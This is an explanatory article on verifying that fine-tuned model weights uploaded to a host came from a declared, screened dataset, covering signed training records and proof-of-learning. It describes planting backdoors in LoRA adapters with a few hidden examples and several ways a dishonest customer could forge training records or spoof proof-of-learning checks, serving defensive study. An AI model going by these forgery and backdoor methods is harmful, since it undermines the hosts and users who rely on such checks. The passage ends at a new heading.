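# Proving that uploaded model weights came from a declared training dataset

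## What a host would have to verify about uploaded weights

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task or style of answer. A business can send its examples to a hosting company, which trains the model on its own machines and then runs it, or it can train the model elsewhere and upload the resulting weights. In the first case, the host sees the training data and can refuse it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes such a screen in the Azure cloud. Before training starts, the service checks the examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and fails the job if it finds too much harmful content. It also tests the finished model before anyone can deploy it.

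When a customer uploads weights, the host receives a file of numbers. Together AI, a company that runs customers' models, checks that the file has the right format and fits the base model the customer named. A customer whose training examples would fail a data screen can therefore train on them elsewhere and upload only the resulting weights.

A host cannot simply read the training data from the weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed 48 models with a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger in the input. It flagged none of them when given a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed each model's weights. Given a comparison of the models' outputs, it flagged 41, and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean models. That result covers one summary format and two training configurations, but *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA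 Fine-Tunes* (2026) found a similar difference. Over 36 training runs on a small model, the broad subject area of the training data could be identified from the outputs, while accuracy from the weights alone was indistinguishable from chance. A host can therefore learn something about the training data by testing an uploaded model, but knowing the subject area is not enough to identify the individual examples.

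One possible remedy is to require the customer to declare a training dataset, which the host then screens. The customer must also prove the provenance claim, which is that training on this dataset, and on nothing else, produced the uploaded weights. The research literature calls the customer the "prover" and the host the "verifier".

### How training turns data into weights

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in them. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number for how badly the model predicts them. It also computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the loss rises, and moves each weight a little the other way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the basic step as

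Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇Lᵢ₋₁

where Wᵢ stands for all the weights after step i, η for the learning rate (the size of the move) and L for the average loss over the batch. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. Most fine-tuning programs use a refinement of this rule, such as the AdamW optimizer, which carries running averages of earlier gradients from step to step. A checkpoint, the copy of the weights that a program saves part-way through training, must include those averages if someone is to resume from it exactly.

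Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the final weights depend on the order of the data. They also depend on the settings and on the random seeds used to draw the starting weights and shuffle the examples. A dataset determines the final weights only in combination with the order, settings, seeds and starting weights, and even then small rounding differences arise between machines. A training transcript records the dataset and these other inputs, along with the checkpoints. Replay means rerunning some or all of the recorded steps to check whether they produce the recorded weights.

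Customers seldom retrain a whole model. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is explained in the documentation for Isambard, a supercomputing service. For a d × k weight matrix W, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A (r × k) and B (d × r). The model then computes Wx + (α/r)BAx instead of Wx, where α is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank. The trained A and B matrices together form the adapter, a small file that is useless without its base weights.

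A customer might train a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's openly published model with eight billion weights. A rank-r adapter adds r(d + k) parameters for each d × k matrix it adapts. With the dimensions in *Turbo Connection* (2026), the seven matrices in a layer add 81,920 × r parameters in total, and the model has 32 layers. At rank 16 the adapter therefore has 41.9 million parameters, the figure that *L1RA* (2025) also reports for Llama 3 8B. At 16 bits each, they take up 84 MB, compared with about 16 GB for the base weights.

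The customer declares 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) and trains for 3 epochs at batch size 16, which makes 1,875 steps and 15 million tokens. This run is not unusual. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) used the same number of examples and epochs to train adapters of ranks 4 to 32 on a nine-billion-parameter model. A run of this size takes hours on one data-center GPU, so the host and the customer could both repeat it, whereas they could not practically repeat the original training of a large model.

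### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Almost every scheme for proving the provenance claim uses a few tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value, commonly 32 bytes. NIST, the US standards institute, calls a hash algorithm secure when nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. Changing one character of one example therefore changes the dataset's hash. A host can also check an 84 MB adapter or a 16 GB base model against a published hash without comparing the files number by number.

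A commitment fixes a file at a point in time. The customer sends the host a hash of the dataset, and if the customer later produces the dataset, the host recomputes the hash to check that it is the same one. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes a commitment as binding the prover to a value while keeping that value hidden. A bare hash does not hide contents that are easy to guess, so the customer mixes in a random number before hashing. The commitment has to be made before training, because a customer who commits afterward could have chosen a convenient file.

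For a dataset, it helps to commit to each example separately. A Merkle tree hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value, the root, remains. The root commits the customer to all 10,000 examples. To show later that a particular example was among them, the customer reveals that example and the 14 neighboring hashes on its path to the root, which total less than half a kilobyte. The customer can keep the other 9,999 examples private.

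A signer computes a digital signature from a file using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer signed exactly this file, but the check doesn't show whether the file's contents are true.

### The provenance claim in five parts

None of these tools connects a dataset to a set of weights. A customer can commit to a harmless dataset, sign the commitment, and upload weights that have nothing to do with it. To close the gap, a host would have to establish five things:

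1. The declared dataset is the one the host screened.
2. Training started from the published base weights.
3. The declared training program ran, with the declared settings.
4. Nothing else went in, neither undeclared data nor edits to the weights.
5. The weights the host serves are the weights the proof covers.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) aim to prove much the same claim, that a released model was trained from a public starting point, under a declared program, on a dataset to which the trainer had committed. Each part of this claim can fail while the others hold, so the parts are best considered separately.

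Unless someone checks that the dataset in the proof is the one that was screened, a customer can submit one file for screening and a valid proof about another. Proofs of training generally don't include this check. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) takes the committed dataset as given, notes that earlier work does too, and leaves its authenticity to trusted sources or additional proofs. A host that did the screening can do the check itself by hashing the file it screened and accepting only proofs that contain that hash. But training programs cut, format and filter the text before using it, so a host that screens the raw file also has to know how this preparation changes it.

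If the host doesn't check the starting weights, a customer can train on forbidden data first and then run the declared fine-tuning on top, and every entry in the transcript will still be true. Adapters make this harder, because the host adds the adapter to its own copy of the base weights and never loads the customer's copy. But a customer can still start from an adapter that has already been trained. Normally matrix B starts at zero and matrix A at random values, and the host must fix the starting values of both to rule out earlier training.

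Honest customers will also have trouble meeting these requirements. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) applied two simple checks to 80 randomly chosen public adapters, testing whether the declared base model matched exactly and whether the adapter changed the model by more than a negligible amount. Only 7.5% passed both. Among the adapters that would load, 66% had a mismatched base. Most of these mismatches are presumably due to careless labeling rather than fraud, but a host that required proofs would have to reject the same files.

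The training program matters because the examples alone do not determine what a model learns. A customer who alters the loss function can reward behavior that no example contains, and screening the examples would not catch this. The code can also contain training data, such as a list of sentences hidden in a formatting routine. The host therefore has to require a standard program or have someone read the customer's, as well as verify that the declared program ran.

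Hidden additions to the training data are the hardest failure to rule out, and a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained rank-16 adapters to recognize malicious instructions in user prompts, but added examples that taught them to accept any prompt opening with a certain phrase. With 25 such examples, about 4% of the training set, the backdoor worked every time on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 95%. On a seven-billion-parameter model, 15 examples were enough. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 25 would be 0.25%. Lelle did not test so small a share, so the number may not carry over, but the result suggests how little a customer might need to hide. A customer could also edit a few weights by hand after the last training step, which would leave no trace in the data.

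A list of training data cannot prove that nothing else was used. A host can only establish this indirectly, by confirming that the declared batches account for the entire change from the starting weights to the final ones. Any tolerance for rounding errors or for steps the host did not check also leaves room for undeclared data.

Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, warn that a provider can have one model audited and put another into production. Checking the served weights seems relatively easy for a host, because it stores the uploaded file and can compare hashes whenever it loads the model, treating every new version as a new claim. But the host must also keep track of its own changes. Together AI merges an adapter into its base model at deployment, so no file on the server then matches the upload's hash. According to AWS's *Use Custom model import to import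 a customized open-source model*, Amazon's Bedrock service overrides one configuration value of imported Llama 3 models. Customers may also upload more than weights. According to Fireworks AI's *Custom Models*, those who upload a full model can supply their own chat template, the pattern that wraps each user's message before the model receives it. A customer could write standing instructions into that template without making a proof about the weights false.

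### The customer as adversary

Whether a proof of training is reliable depends on who is trying to fake it. The first schemes guarded against model theft. Jia and colleagues wanted a model's rightful owner to be able to prove having trained it, against someone who had obtained the weights and claimed the work. Their thief knows the architecture and the weights and has the full training dataset, but lacks the random choices of the original run. The thief mainly wants to avoid the computation that training requires, so their analysis counts a spoof, a false training record that passes the check, as a success only if it takes less computation than honest training did.

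Unlike the thief, a customer with something to hide did train the model, and so has the seeds, the checkpoints and the true order of the data. This customer isn't trying to save computation, and for the 84 MB adapter above could easily afford to spend ten times the cost of the original run on constructing a cleaner history. The host therefore can't rely on the argument that spoofing costs at least as much as training to protect against this customer.

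Spot checks are also more likely to catch a thief than the customer. A thief with no real training record has to invent nearly all of it, so a few checks will probably hit an invented step. The customer's record can be accurate except at the steps that used the hidden examples. Suppose the 25 hidden examples go through training three times, in batches of their own, and fill five steps. A host that replays a random 1% of the 1,875 recorded steps (19 steps) has about a 5% chance of replaying at least one of those five.

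Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, require a proof of which data produced a model to withstand every computationally feasible attack, not only those that use less compute than the original training run. They acknowledge that a check using much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few points. They therefore rely on the adversary being cautious and lying only when it expects to go undetected. This is a fair assumption about a business that could lose its account, but a poor one about someone who has just opened an account under a false name.

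In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) assume that the trainer controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, but cannot break the cryptography, for example by finding two files with the same hash. Their working system also includes a deliberately scrambled program that runs alongside the training and checks the rest of the system. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, extract its code, or change it without spoiling the record. A customer who uploads weights has the same control as this trainer, on machines the host has never seen, so a host that relied on such a program would have to make the same assumption about the customer.

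The host has some advantages that verifiers in the literature often lack. It has already read the declared dataset to screen it, and it will hold the weights to serve them, so the proof doesn't have to hide either from the host. It can set conditions before training begins, such as a commitment to the dataset or a seed that the host chooses. It can also decline to serve a model without having to show that the customer cheated.

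## Signed training records

At minimum, a host could ask the customer to keep a training transcript, sign it and hand it over with the weights. Software companies already publish similar records to show how they built a program, and engineers have adapted several of their tools to AI models.

### Building a record for one adapter

For the Llama adapter described above, the customer would go through five steps:

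1. Before training, compute the Merkle root of the 10,000 examples, and hash the base weights, the training code and the settings. The base weights come as several files, so the customer hashes each file and then hashes the list of results.
2. Hash the adapter's starting values.
3. During training, add an entry to the transcript after every step or every checkpoint, and link it to the entry before.
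4. After the last step, write a manifest, which is a short list of all these hashes, and sign it.
5. Post the signed manifest, or only its hash, to a public log.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose a training ledger that works much like this. Each entry holds the step number, the ID numbers of the documents in the batch, the model's scores on a validation set, and a commitment to the updated weights. The entries form a hash chain:

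h₀ = C₀

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Here C₀ is the commitment to the starting weights, and H is SHA-256, a standard hash function, applied to the previous chain value joined to the new entry. If someone changes entry 900, h₉₀₀ and every later value up to h₁₈₇₅ change. An auditor who has the original h₁₈₇₅ can detect the change by recomputing the chain. The sample program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a log of events in a model's development and deployment, and reports the position of the first mismatch.

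The chain does not prevent tampering by a customer who holds the only copy. That customer can change entry 900 and quickly recompute the last 976 values to make the chain consistent again. The record becomes fixed only when someone else holds the final value, which is why that value is signed and posted.

The host also has to specify what the dataset root covers. In the ledger that Xu and colleagues propose, the root covers the documents' ID numbers but not their text, so a customer could keep the IDs and replace the text. A host should require a root computed from the examples themselves, in the form the training program reads.

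Recording every step is practical for an adapter. Hashing its 84 MB of weights after each of 1,875 steps means processing about 158 GB over the whole run, and doing so every hundredth step reduces that to less than 2 GB. These totals exclude the optimizer's running averages. For larger models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that hashing the weights sequentially would slow training significantly. It proposes splitting them into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashing the results together.

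The finished manifest could look like this:

| Field | Content for the example adapter |
|---|---|
| Subject | Name and hash of the 84 MB adapter file |
| Base weights | "Llama 3.1 8B" and the hash of its list of file hashes |
| Declared dataset | Merkle root and number of examples (10,000) |
| Starting adapter | C₀ and the random seed that produced it |
| Training code | Hash of the program and its libraries |
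| Settings | Rank 16, batch size 16, 3 epochs, optimizer, learning rate, data order |
| Environment | GPU model, driver, compiler and library versions |
| Transcript | Number of entries (1,875) and the final chain value h₁₈₇₅ |
| Signer | Identity, time and signature over all the fields above |

Customers may leave out the environment, which can make the result hard to reproduce. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied this problem in quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits and is much simpler than training. Of 198 popular repositories of quantized models, none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and,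 for some models, the exact rounding recipe, seven of eight target files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. A host that may later want to rerun a customer's training therefore has to ask for these details in advance.

### Signing and posting it

Sigstore, a free signing service for software, lets the customer sign files without managing a long-lived private key. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes, the customer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. The customer signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor. The log is an append-only Merkle tree, so an operator who removed or altered an old entry would change a root that other people have already seen. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital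 Supply Chains*, a general standard for such logs by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues.

Web browsers rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) explains that the logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they let interested parties detect it. A website's owner knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognize a false one. Training records have no equivalent of the website owner. Only the customer knows which data went into the adapter, so a false record could remain in a public log for years undetected.

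### What existing tools record

A framework called in-toto supplies the basic format. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that an in-toto statement names a subject, the type of claim, and the claim itself. The manifest above fits this format, with the adapter as the subject and the other fields as the claim. A chain of such statements lets a verifier check that the expected parties carried out the expected steps.

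SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses in-toto statements to record how a program was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record contains the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of everything the build depended on. For a fine-tuning run, those dependencies would include the dataset and the base weights.

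In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) format as a signed list of a model's finished files with a hash for each. The list helps a host confirm that it is serving exactly the files the customer signed. But when they announced the format in June 2025, it had no dedicated field for training-data sources, although they planned to add one.

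An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model, such as datasets, base model, software and configuration. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for these. An inventory's reliability depends on how it is filled in. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposal that relies on entries typed by the developer, with no hashes or signatures. It also describes a tool that compiles the inventory from a model's public page after the upload, and so repeats whatever the uploader wrote there.

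C2PA, a coalition that developed signed origin labels for photographs and video, has extended its labels to models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers LoRA adapters, listing the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients" that can each carry a location and a hash. Model providers can also label intermediate checkpoints, with the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as ingredients. A host could use this format almost unchanged, but like any list of training data, it cannot rule out the use of unlisted data.

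*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines several of these tools. It places a program called an attestation client inside the training provider's system. The client hashes every file that enters or leaves a training job and monitors the job while it runs. When the job ends, the client signs a record in C2PA's format with a key generated inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor. The record also contains the hashes of the records for the job's inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages. All records go into an extended version of Rekor, which also stores the expected hashes of known files and system components. A verification service checks the signatures and file hashes, then the account of how the job ran, and finally the chain of earlier records.

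Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on fine-tuning jobs for two fairly small language models, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all their tests. They call these measurements preliminary and do not break them down by model or hardware. They also found GPUs harder to cover than ordinary processors, which matters for the Llama adapter because nearly all its training would run on a GPU.

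### What a signature proves

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the general form of a provenance claim as a statement that someone generated model X by following process P with inputs I, "as attested by identity A". A valid signature shows that A made this statement and that nobody has changed it since. The log shows a time by which the statement existed, whereas without it the only date is the one the signer wrote down.

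The signature does not establish that the statement was true when A signed it or, as Kainan and Hershman add, that A included every relevant fact. For example, a sample record in Sharif (2026), *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a now-expired draft standard, contains the Merkle root of the training data and a field for the number of suspicious documents found in screening, which is set to 0. A host can check the root against the data, but the zero is just a number that the signer entered.

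Suppose a customer submits a harmless dataset, which passes the host's screen, and then trains on a different one. The customer posts the Merkle root of the harmless dataset before starting. During training, the customer's program records the true hash of the adapter after each step, but it lists batches from the harmless dataset instead of the ones it used. The customer then signs the manifest and uploads the adapter.

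The host now runs the four checks that Xu and colleagues set out for an auditor. It recomputes the dataset root, which matches the file it screened. It replays the hash chain and reaches the signed final value. It compares the first and last commitments with the expected starting weights and the uploaded adapter, and both match because the customer recorded them truthfully. It checks the recorded scores for consistency, and they agree because the customer measured them on the real checkpoints. The record therefore passes all four checks even though every batch it lists is false.

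The customer needs only a few lines of code and almost no extra computation to carry out the forgery. It works because none of the four checks verifies that the batch named in an entry produced the change in the weights at that step. To verify this, someone has to recompute the steps or prove them cryptographically. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger protects the integrity of the record but does not prove that the training ran correctly.

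Liu and Tsai also point out that a dishonest publisher can validly sign a quantized model file that contains a backdoor.

### Who signs

When the customer signs the training record, the same party runs the training, writes the record and holds the key, so it could sign a false record. SLSA's lowest level, where a record exists but may be unsigned, has much the same weakness, and SLSA's *Build* calls records at that level "trivial to bypass or forge". The customer's signature makes it harder for outsiders to alter the record, but the host is worried about the customer falsifying it.

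An independent training service can produce a more trustworthy record because it observes the run and has no stake in the result. At SLSA's second level, a hosted platform generates and signs the record. At the third level, the platform must also keep its signing key out of reach of any step the user defines. This matters for fine-tuning because customers often bring their own training scripts, and a script that could read the key could sign any record.

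Vandendriessche and colleagues built a service of this kind, AIBoMGen. A customer submits a dataset, a model and training settings, but no code. The service trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and a bill of materials. Generating these documents took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. It would take longer for the Llama adapter, because the service would have to hash 16 GB of base weights, but the hashing time does not grow with the length of the run.

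The customer from the forgery above could not fool this service in the same way, because the service hashes the dataset it trains on. If the customer had it train on the other dataset, the record would contain that dataset's root, and the host would see that it had never screened that file. If the customer altered the adapter after downloading it, the adapter's hash would no longer match the one in the record. The host would still have to compare the input model's hash with that of the published base weights to rule out earlier training.

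Using an independent training service gives customers less flexibility. AIBoMGen, a prototype, supports only approved TensorFlow programs for classification and regression, so it could not train the Llama adapter today. It also needs access to the customer's data, and a customer willing to accept that could often let the host do the training. An independent service is therefore most useful to customers who want to train once and deploy with several hosts, or who already train on another company's platform. The host should accept records only from services it has vetted, since a customer could set up a "training service" under another name.

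A machine can also sign, as in Atlas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that individual chips could occasionally hash the weights in their memory and sign the result. The customer can then own the computer, provided the hardware keeps the signing key from them. The host must instead trust the chip's manufacturer and the software that decides what the chip signs. A signed hash of the weights shows only that they were in memory, so the machine would also have to account for the data and the training program.

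A host should decide beforehand what it will accept from each signer. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a general rule for engineering evidence, under which someone other than the source decides which facts the source can establish, and any claim beyond those does not count. Under such a rule, a host could accept the customer's signature as proof of which dataset the customer declared, but not as proof that the weights came from that dataset. To establish where the weights came from, the host would need a signature from a service or machine that observed the training and that the customer could not direct.

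### Why a host might still require them

Signed records are worth requiring even from customers who sign for themselves, mainly because the records add little overhead to training. Liu and Sharma report that even their much more demanding system, which logs every update and replays some of them, made training at most 1.19 times slower for a two-billion-parameter model.

A public log also dates the claim, so the host can confirm that the customer committed to the dataset before training. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. Posting chain values during the run would give stronger evidence, because a dishonest customer would have to commit to a false history before learning which steps the host will check.

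Most importantly, a signed record links a false claim to whoever signed it. Google (2023) gave this as a reason for signing models, since users could trace a tampered model to its signer. If an adapter later turns out to have a backdoor, the host can ask for the dataset and checkpoints behind the signed hashes and rerun the training. A customer who trained on other data would have no checkpoints from an honest run to hand over. The host could then close the account, and the signed false statement might also support a legal claim.

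Signing a training record deters only customers with something to lose. The SLSA specification similarly describes its second level as a deterrent to unsophisticated attackers and those who face legal or financial risk. A Sigstore identity can be an ordinary online account, so a host that wants signatures to deter customers would have to tie the signing identity to a verified business or a contract. For customers it cannot identify, the host would have to test the record itself before serving the model.

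## Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

The forged record in the previous section passed because nobody checked whether each listed batch had produced the change in the weights at that step. Jia and colleagues designed such a check, called proof-of-learning. The customer saves checkpoints during training, and the host reruns parts of the training to see whether it arrives at the same weights. The training program needs only some extra logging. Other researchers broke the original version the same year, using weaknesses that also matter for a host.

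### What the customer records and the host reruns

The customer's record is a tuple of four lists, (W, I, H, A). W holds the checkpoints, which the customer saves every k steps. I holds the indices of the examples in each batch. H holds a hash of each batch's contents, as a commitment. A holds whatever else a rerun needs, such as the optimizer and the learning rate. The customer encrypts the record for the host, signs it, and can post the signature to a public log.

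The host then takes these steps:

1. It checks the starting weights. If the customer claims a random start, the host runs a statistical test of whether the weights fit the claimed distribution. If the customer started from an existing model, the host asks for that model's own proof.
2. For each epoch, it measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints, and picks the Q largest moves.
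3. For each of these moves, it checks the hashes of the listed batches, loads the checkpoint Wₜ, and runs the k recorded steps itself. This gives its own version of the next checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ.
4. It accepts the move if

d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between two sets of weights, such as the ordinary Euclidean distance, and δ is the tolerance.

If the customer saved the Llama adapter every 100 steps, the 1,875 training steps would be split into 19 intervals. The 20 checkpoints would take up about 1.7 GB, not counting the optimizer's running averages.

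A host that reran an interval of the forged record with the listed batches would get different weights from those recorded. It would reject the record only if the difference exceeded δ.

### Why the host needs a tolerance

Two honest runs of the same training steps rarely give exactly the same weights. Computers round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software, and each small difference carries over into the next training step.

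Jia and colleagues model this as a small amount of independent noise at every step. They show that the entropy of the training process, a measure of how unpredictable its path is, then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of paths that training could take grows exponentially. The host therefore reruns short stretches, each from the customer's own checkpoint, instead of repeating the whole run and comparing only the final weights.

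An error counts as large or small relative to a reference distance, d_ref, which is the distance between two models trained on the same dataset with the same architecture, but from different random starting weights and with the batches in a different order. The normalized error is the error divided by d_ref. A value of 0 means the rerun matched perfectly, and a value near 1 means it ended about as far away as a separately trained model would. The tolerance has to lie between the largest error in an honest rerun and d_ref.

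They tested the scheme on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100, each with 50,000 small training images. They trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each run took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. The Euclidean d_ref was 71.4 for CIFAR-10 and 58.2 for CIFAR-100.

Rerunning the whole CIFAR-10 training with the same starting weights, data and order gave a normalized error of 0.955, so the second model was almost as far from the first as an unrelated model would have been. Rerunning one step at a time gave an error of only 0.001. Software settings that force repeatable operations reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

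The larger model was also harder to check over moderate intervals. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the honest experiments with a checkpoint every 100 steps and measured a normalized error of 0.033 on CIFAR-10 and 0.333 on CIFAR-100. To avoid rejecting honest customers at that interval, a host would have to accept errors as large as a third of the distance between unrelated CIFAR-100 models.

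### Checking only the largest updates

Rerunning every interval takes about as much computation as training, so Jia and colleagues looked for a check that needs less. They reasoned that honest training moves the weights a little at a time, whereas a thief who invents a history for a stolen model has to make a jump somewhere. They tested this by splicing together two genuine records, one from a random start to a partly trained model and the other from the stolen weights to a slightly fine-tuned copy. The jump between them was about as large as d_ref and far larger than any honest step. Checking the largest update in each epoch, 200 of the 78,000 steps in total, was enough to find it. Checking 200 random steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

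This rule works better for catching a thief than for catching a customer who trains on 25 hidden examples, because the customer makes no such jump. The hidden batches can move the weights about as far as any others do, so the host would have no reason to single out those steps.

Jia and colleagues pointed out a weakness in their own rule. An attacker who knows Q could make Q genuine but very large updates in every epoch, and the host would then check only those. They suggested using a larger Q, adding some random checks, or testing the checkpoints' accuracy, which very large updates would probably reduce.

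### Fitting the data to invented checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues published the first successful attack. Their attacker has the final weights and a training dataset, but not the original training history. The attacker invents the checkpoints and then alters the training images until training on them appears to lead from one checkpoint to the next.

The simplest version of the attack trained normally for a while and then altered one batch so that it would move the model all the way to the stolen weights. It failed, and its error on CIFAR-10 was still 0.28 after about as much computing time as honest training took, compared with 0.033 for an honest record.

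A second version made the task easier by keeping all the moves small:

1. The attacker draws random starting weights from the permitted distribution. The largest value goes where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The starting weights still pass the statistical test, but they now lie closer to the stolen model.
2. The attacker spaces the checkpoints evenly between the start and the stolen weights, so that neighboring checkpoints are less than δ apart.
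3. The attacker alters the images until the model predicts them almost perfectly, which makes the gradient nearly zero.

When the verifier reruns an interval with these images, the weights barely move from the starting checkpoint. That checkpoint is within δ of the next one, so the interval passes. Ten rounds of alteration reduced the squared size of the gradient from about 61 to 0.12, and the changes to the images were invisible.

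Inventing each step takes as much work as 31 gradient computations, so the attacker saves work only if the invented history is shorter than the real one. On CIFAR-10, invented records of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed verification and took less time to make than the real record. On CIFAR-100, the range was 1,300 to 1,700 steps. A faster version of the attack, which altered the 100 batches of an interval together, widened the ranges to 1,000–6,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,500–4,000 on CIFAR-100.

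Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included all seven designers of the original scheme, tried to reproduce this attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* and found that it relied on the attacker choosing the checkpoint interval. The attack worked on CIFAR-100 with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 0.1. When they made both ten times smaller, the alteration of the images no longer converged. Since the verifier should set the interval, it can block this attack by choosing a short one.

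Zhang and colleagues add that a verifier who knows the dataset beforehand can easily defeat the attack by checking that nobody has altered it. A host that has screened the dataset can make this check, but it doesn't help if the customer prepared the altered examples before the screening. A customer could train in private, construct a matching dataset, and then submit that dataset for screening. The host can prevent this by choosing the random seed after the customer has committed to the data, so that the customer can't predict which examples will fall into which batch. Text also gives the attacker less room than images do, because a word can't change imperceptibly as a pixel can.

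### Many small moves inside the tolerance

Fang and colleagues found a way to exploit the tolerance that takes much less computation and doesn't require altering any data. In their infinitesimal-update attack, the attacker draws random starting weights, places checkpoints along a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and declares a learning rate close to zero. The batches can contain anything, because with such a small learning rate the rerun barely moves the weights, whatever the gradient is.

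As an example, take a normalized tolerance of 0.008, the value they used, and suppose that the invented start is at a distance of 1 from the stolen weights, about as far as two unrelated models are from each other. The attacker divides the line into 1,000 equal moves:

Wᵢ = W₀ + (i/1000)(W_final − W₀)

The verifier loads W₀ and reruns the first interval. Because the learning rate is almost zero, the rerun ends at W₀ again. The recorded W₁ is 0.001 away, an eighth of the tolerance, so the verifier accepts the move. The next 999 intervals pass in the same way. The verifier has accepted a path from random weights to the stolen model, although no training took place.

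Checking more intervals doesn't help, because every one of them passes. Fang and colleagues let their verifier check every update, and the false records still passed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A shorter checkpoint interval doesn't help either. At one step per checkpoint, the verifier could lower the tolerance to about 0.001, the error of honest reruns on CIFAR-10. But each move in a false record of 78,000 steps would then be 0.000013, still 78 times smaller than the tolerance.

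This check is weak because the tolerance limits the size of each error separately but doesn't restrict its direction. Rounding errors in an honest run don't consistently move the weights toward any particular point. In the false record, every error points toward the stolen weights, so the errors add up to the whole distance.

The attack takes very little compute. Fang and colleagues calculate that each invented checkpoint takes at most one forward pass (running the model once without computing a gradient). An honest training step takes about three, so 100 honest steps take about 300. Inventing 100 steps by altering images, with ten rounds of alteration for each, would take at least 43,100 forward passes.

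A host can block this version of the attack by fixing the learning rate and the dataset in advance. But a customer could use the same weakness while training on the declared data at the declared learning rate. After each interval, the customer would move the weights slightly toward weights trained on hidden data. The host's rerun would differ from the record only by that shift, and if the difference were smaller than δ, the host would accept it as rounding error.

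### Drawing attention to genuine updates

The second attack from Fang and colleagues uses the trick that Jia and colleagues had warned about. The attacker again places one checkpoint per epoch along a line from a random start to the stolen weights. At the start of each epoch, the attacker makes Q genuine updates with a large learning rate, then moves in a straight line to the next epoch's checkpoint in steps smaller than any of those updates. The verifier checks the Q largest updates, which are the genuine ones, and finds them all correct.

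With Q set to 5, this worked every time. If the attacker saves a checkpoint at every step, an epoch of 390 steps takes at most about 405 forward passes, compared with 1,170 for honest training. The verifier would have caught the false updates by checking a few more updates per epoch, but an attacker who knows the new number can make more genuine updates.

Fang and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond this one rule. To check only some of the updates safely, a verifier would need a subset that contains an invalid update whenever the full record does. They call such a subset representative, and nobody knows how to find one smaller than the whole record. The size of each update, taken alone, is weak evidence of whether the others are valid.

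### A tolerance that shrinks with the update

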